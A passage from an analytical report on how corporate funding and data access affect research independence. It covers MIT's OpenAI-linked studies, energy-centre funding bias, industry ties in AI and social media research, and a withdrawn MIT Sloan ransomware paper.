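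The colleagues had a point about the evidence, because the trial can show little about cause. Still, a break reminder is an easy precaution, and OpenAI had the data to run a better study. MIT's researchers could publish their findings but could not control how OpenAI used them. The same laboratory later found that a newer OpenAI model handled simulated mental health crises much better, so its findings on the company's products have been mixed.

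### A study that didn't need OpenAI

The paired studies are a poor test of whether MIT researchers will publish findings that OpenAI dislikes, because OpenAI agreed to take part and its staff helped write both papers. A better test is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab released in June 2025. Maes, who also worked on the paired studies and holds the consortium grant on agents, co-wrote that paper.

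Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while scalp sensors recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and had more trouble quoting from essays they had just written. The paper's subtitle refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt", an unfavorable description of the effects of using a product that OpenAI sells to universities.

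The evidence is weaker than the publicity suggested. Critics objected to the small sample, and only 18 people returned for the final session, when the researchers swapped the conditions. Weaker brain connectivity during one essay task also isn't evidence of lasting damage. People probably do less mental arithmetic when they use a calculator, too. Kosmyna asked journalists not to report that ChatGPT makes people stupid.

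The study's publication matters more to the question of independence than its flaws do. OpenAI had been a founding member for about four months when researchers at MIT published a result that reflected badly on its main product. At least some researchers there evidently felt free to publish such a result. But this is one paper from one laboratory, and it can't show whether other researchers dropped similar ideas. Anyone with ChatGPT, some volunteers and the right equipment could also have attempted the study, so OpenAI had no chance to refuse.

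### Why data can matter more than a fee

Researchers who lose a grant can look for another funder, but those who want to know how millions of people talk to ChatGPT depend on OpenAI for the data. The company can therefore decide which questions outsiders get to study by choosing which data to share, even if it gives them no funding.

The most useful precedent is Meta's agreement, before the 2020 US election, to work with outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affect politics. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur and described it in *Independence by Permission* (2023). The academics had the final say over the papers' conclusions. Wagner judged the work rigorous and trustworthy but advised against using the project as a model for future collaborations.

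He objected that Meta held the raw data and understood how its systems worked, while the academics didn't always know enough to ask for what they needed. Meta had little incentive to volunteer it. The academics were independent only because Meta allowed it, and only within the project Meta had agreed to. That is a more serious problem than a company interfering with a draft, because honest researchers can follow every rule and still miss the most important question.

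The platform study of ChatGPT fits this description closely. MIT's authors could comment on the results, but outsiders can't rerun the analysis on the same conversations. OpenAI had good reason to keep the conversations private, since people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a stranger. The trial gave MIT much more access. Participants had consented to share their conversations, and the Media Lab received them and could do its own analysis, though the lab still depended on OpenAI to set up the accounts and hand over the data.

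OpenAI has since offered some outsiders more formal terms. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced agreements with four organisations that examine AI systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These terms are better than those of the paired studies in one respect, since the assessors don't need OpenAI employees as co-authors. Co-authors normally have to approve a paper before it is published, which gives each side an informal veto. The terms on confidential information and delays resemble MIT's standard rules for sponsors. But under either arrangement OpenAI has some control over what outsiders see, and a right to publish is less useful to a researcher who never saw the relevant data.

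None of this means MIT should refuse to work with OpenAI. Outsiders needed the company's data to learn that emotional use is concentrated in a small group of heavy users. An ordinary survey would probably have found too few of them to study. The trial could measure loneliness and contact with friends, which don't show up in OpenAI's logs. Phang and colleagues rightly argue that the two methods complement each other.

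OpenAI could improve the collaboration by letting an outside team choose which groups of users to analyse and having a third party hold a protected copy of the data so that other researchers could check the results. Protecting users' privacy would make these changes slow and expensive, but they would still do more for research independence than a larger donation to MIT.

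## What studies of company-funded research have found

Researchers who compare company-funded work with other work in energy policy, AI, social media research and medicine usually find a difference, but it is much harder to show that the money caused it. No one seems to have studied bias in a consortium quite like MIT's, so the evidence comes from other arrangements.

### University energy centres

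The closest parallel is *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022), which examined reports from 26 academic energy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada, including the MIT Energy Initiative. The paper names the centres at MIT, Columbia and Stanford as recipients of particularly large donations from the oil and gas industry. Most of these centres' reports aren't peer reviewed, yet US Senate committees have held hearings on some of them.

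The researchers sorted the centres by how much they seemed to depend on fossil fuel money, then ran 1,168,194 sentences through VADER, a program that scores how positive or negative a sentence's words are. Centres with heavy fossil fuel funding wrote more positively when they mentioned natural gas. Their sentences about gas were as positive as those of the American Gas Association, which promotes the fuel. Centres that depended less on fossil fuel money were more positive about solar and hydropower than about gas.

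Jason Bordoff, of Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, and the Columbia economist Geoffrey Heal have disputed these findings. The study criticises Bordoff's centre, among others, so he has an obvious interest in the outcome, but some of the objections are good. VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence, not its attitude to gas. In *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, Bordoff and Heal (2025) tested VADER on a sentence about people being happy to be rid of natural gas, and the program gave it a very positive score of 0.735 on a scale from −1 to 1.

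Bordoff and Heal also found that about a third of the 1,556 "sentences" on gas from Columbia's reports weren't proper sentences. This third included tables, page headers and footnotes, and VADER rated almost 80% of it positive. When Bordoff and Heal asked ChatGPT about the attitude to gas in all 1,556, the positive share fell from 68% to 24%, and ChatGPT rated most of the rest neutral.

This makes the scores a poor measure of the Columbia centre's views on gas. But Bordoff and Heal rechecked only Columbia's reports, so their work doesn't show that the gap between centres would disappear with a better tool. If VADER scores all reports too favourably, the scores of centres without fossil fuel money are inflated too. Settling this would require rescoring the reports from all 26 centres with a better tool.

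The choice of comparison is probably a bigger problem. Columbia's centre writes about pipelines, prices and wars, while many of the centres in the comparison group concentrate on climate change. An analyst explaining how Europe coped without Russian gas will use different words from one adding up methane leaks, whoever pays them. Some of the results also don't fit the headline finding. Bordoff and Heal (2025) report in *Comments on Almond et al* that the centres with less fossil fuel money were more positive about oil than the fossil-funded ones, and more positive about gas than about wind. If donations bought praise, oil should have benefited as well, since most of the donors earn far more from oil than from gas.

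Almond and colleagues also found that fossil-funded centres wrote more positively when they mentioned companies that funded them. Differences in topic don't explain this result so easily. But VADER would also give a high score to a polite thank-you, and it gave 0.89 to the title page and acknowledgements of one Columbia report.

A selection effect could also explain the main finding, since an oil company may prefer to give to a centre that already considers gas useful. Comparing each centre's reports before and after its first large gift would help test this, but the researchers found little information on when donors gave or how much. Only 23% of the reports that the MIT, Columbia and Stanford centres published from 2009 to 2020 acknowledged their funding.

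The dispute is ongoing, and the Columbia centre's page *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* links to a further paper from September 2025 that concludes the study's analysis doesn't show that funding influenced the centre's research. The original study is a good reason to look for bias at such centres, but it is weak evidence that donors caused any.

### AI and social media research

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study of company-funded AI research, analysed citations to 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. It identified each paper's funders from the acknowledgements. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

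In one study, 12% of industry-funded papers for 2018–22 were classed as highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also cited more recent work, and cited other industry-funded papers about 2% more often than papers with other kinds of funding did. That difference is small for a study whose title refers to "greater insularity".

Citation counts do not measure bias in conclusions. Researchers cite a paper because they used its code, because it came out first, or because they think it is wrong. A company-funded paper that exaggerates a model's abilities could be cited far more than an honest one because other researchers are correcting it. Companies may also fund laboratories that were already famous or subjects that were already popular, which would raise the citation count even if the money had no effect on the research.

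Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined influence more directly in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They checked 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for ties between the people involved and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They counted a tie if someone had received funding from one of these companies, worked there or written a paper with one of its employees, recently enough that the journal's rules required disclosure.

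| Group | Number checked | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 295 | 49% |
| Papers declaring no competing interests | 227 | 42% |
| Authors | 1,210 | 21% |
| Academic editors | 80 | 34% |
| Reviewers who agreed to be named | 82 | 30% |

A reader could have identified a link to industry in only 20% of the papers. There may be more ties than the table shows, because the researchers found editors' company funding mostly from their CVs, and public records showed only 14% of the years of that funding. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration, and almost all authors with six or more of these papers had a tie.

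The study is very good evidence that disclosure fails but, despite its title, weaker evidence of influence. The researchers count someone as tied to industry if they wrote one paper with a Google employee three years ago, even if the new paper is about X. They also estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie among the authors, editors or reviewers, but that assumes anonymous reviewers are as likely to have ties as the few who gave their names.

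Bak-Coleman and colleagues then grouped the papers by subject. If companies had no effect on the choice of topic, about half the papers in each group should have had ties. That was roughly true for mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. But ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred studies of their users to studies of their products, although it appeared in only two of the five groups. The researchers didn't test whether papers with ties reached conclusions more favourable to the companies.

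### Changing minds or choosing people

Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether companies changed what researchers worked on or supported researchers whose priorities already suited the companies. Almost every study of this kind has the same problem.

A selection effect, in which companies fund researchers who already hold favourable views, can distort what the public learns even if no researcher changes their findings to suit a sponsor. Suppose five optimists and five sceptics study AI at work, and each publishes one paper a year. A company then funds the optimists, who start publishing three each. The literature goes from evenly divided to three-quarters optimistic, and a rule against interfering with results would not prevent this.

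Money may also change researchers' minds without their noticing. In *Fossil Fuel Funding Is ‘Embedded’ Across Academia*, the researcher Geoffrey Supran told Inside Climate News that his own contact with the oil industry had been entirely positive until he started paying attention to its politics. He connected this to reciprocity bias, the feeling that one should return a favour. He also said that a conflict of interest doesn't necessarily imply bias.

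One could separate the two explanations by comparing researchers who received company money with similar researchers who applied and narrowly missed out. MIT is well placed to do this because the consortium turned down well over half of the proposals in its first call. In a few years, an outside team could check whether the winners' work had become more favourable to AI than that of the near misses. The comparison would miss researchers who never applied because they disliked the sponsors, but it would still be better than most of the existing evidence.

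Medicine has the best benchmark because so many trials test similar drugs and devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that pools the results of medical studies, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27% more often and favourable overall conclusions 34% more often. These are relative differences, so if half of the other studies had favourable effectiveness results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

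The sponsored studies were no worse on most standard checks of quality, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But a company can still compare its drug with a weak competitor, or pay only for trials it expects to succeed. Some of the gap may therefore come from which drugs and questions companies choose to study, which a reader who checks only the methods would miss.

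In *Unintended consequences of cooperative research* (2001), Behrens and Gray surveyed graduate students and compared those on industry-sponsored projects with those who had government funding or no outside sponsor. They found no significant difference in the climate for academic freedom, although critics often claim that company money makes students less free.

This finding deserves as much weight as a positive finding from a similar survey, but a survey of students has limits. Students can report whether anyone stopped them from publishing, but they are less likely to know which projects their supervisor never proposed. Those who care most about choosing their own questions may also avoid company projects, which could hide a problem. The survey was also done long before companies controlled the models and data that many AI students now need.

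### The withdrawn ransomware paper

In April 2025, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, the member-funded programme whose contract is public, released a working paper with the company Safe Security, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*. It covers ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023–24, and they also put the figure in the subtitle.

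The number came from 2,811 recorded attacks, of which the paper linked 2,272, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" criminal groups. An attack by one of these groups did not necessarily use AI. If a gang used a chatbot to write one email, this method could count every attack it made.

The paper's table lists eight groups, whose attacks add up to exactly 2,272, so the headline figure rests on eight judgements about who uses AI. One group, LockBit, accounts for 815 of the attacks, and without it the share would drop to 52%. The footnote for another, Akira, cites a web page about AI attacks that the group was "poised to unleash" in 2025, after the period the paper covers. The paper also swaps two groups' totals between the text and the table, which suggests that nobody checked it very carefully.

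Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security: Vidit Baxi, a co-founder and its chief information security officer, and Sharavanan Raajah, a threat researcher. The title page discloses both affiliations but identifies the lead author, Michael Siegel, only by his MIT posts, including director of the cybersecurity programme. *Technical Advisory Board*, an undated page on Safe Security's website, lists Siegel as a member, without any mention of whether the company pays him.

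The paper recommended automated, AI-driven measurement of cyber risk and cited a Safe Security blog post about how the company was transforming that field. The company would therefore have benefited if readers overestimated the danger, whereas concerns about corporate funding usually focus on companies hiding the harm their products do.

Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan promoted the result, writing in its *Newsletter #59* (2025) that researchers had been "able to determine" that AI now powered 80% of ransomware attacks. The issue lists items from as late as July 9, so the programme was still promoting the claim about three months after the paper's release.

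Outside security researchers then harshly criticized the paper. Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He objected that it claimed, without evidence, that almost every major ransomware group used AI, and said he monitored many of these groups and knew this wasn't true. He also pointed out that it called Emotet AI-driven, though Emotet hadn't existed for years. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, wrote that he had laughed at the title and laughed harder at the methods.

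MIT Sloan removed the paper and posted a note that it was being updated after "some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that the authors were working on a new version as fast as possible. He said the main points were that criminals' use of AI was increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. These claims are much more modest than the one in the subtitle, and few people would have objected if the paper had made only these.

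The school also rewrote Church's article *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, which had drawn on the paper. According to an editor's note on the article, MIT removed the references to the paper. The article kept the paper's advice on defence and still ends by inviting readers to look into membership of the cybersecurity programme. No revised version of the paper seems to have appeared.

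In this case, a member-funded MIT programme released and promoted a badly supported claim that suited a company whose staff helped to write it. One case isn't enough to establish how often this happens, and it doesn't prove that corporate money was the cause. Academics also write bad papers without any help from companies, and Siegel may have believed the number simply because of the excitement about AI in 2025.

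### What could carry over to the consortium

The tilt in topics seems the finding most likely to apply to the consortium. Meta, Google, Microsoft and X compete with each other, but research with ties to them still leaned towards users' behaviour and away from the platforms. If companies' preferences caused that, having several sponsors didn't prevent it. Seed grants might reduce the problem, because a committee can spread small grants across many subjects, including some that no member company asked for.

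The medical result probably applies much less to seed grants. A drug company often pays for a trial of its own product, and a good result can be very valuable to the company. A sponsor has nothing comparable at stake in a general grant for AI that improvises music. But a member-directed project that tested the member's own software would be much like a company-funded drug trial, so the Cochrane figures would be a reasonable warning.

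Columbia's energy centre describes its donations as general-use gifts that it can spend at its discretion, which makes them more like pooled membership fees than research contracts. If donors did influence the centre's tone, they did so without choosing projects. Problems with the study's measurements make that influence very uncertain, but pooling the money can't be assumed to prevent it.

Poor disclosure could easily carry over to the consortium, and pooling the companies' money might make it worse. A researcher with a seed grant may think of it as MIT's money and not mention OpenAI or Coca-Cola. Releasing the paper and code openly wouldn't reveal the connection. MIT could fix this with little effort by requiring every grant holder to name the member companies in each paper.

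Open release would be more useful against a failure like the ransomware paper. Beaumont could challenge that paper because he could read it and already knew about the ransomware groups. Outsiders would find it much harder to challenge a paper if a member company's staff were co-authors and only that company held the data, as with OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations.
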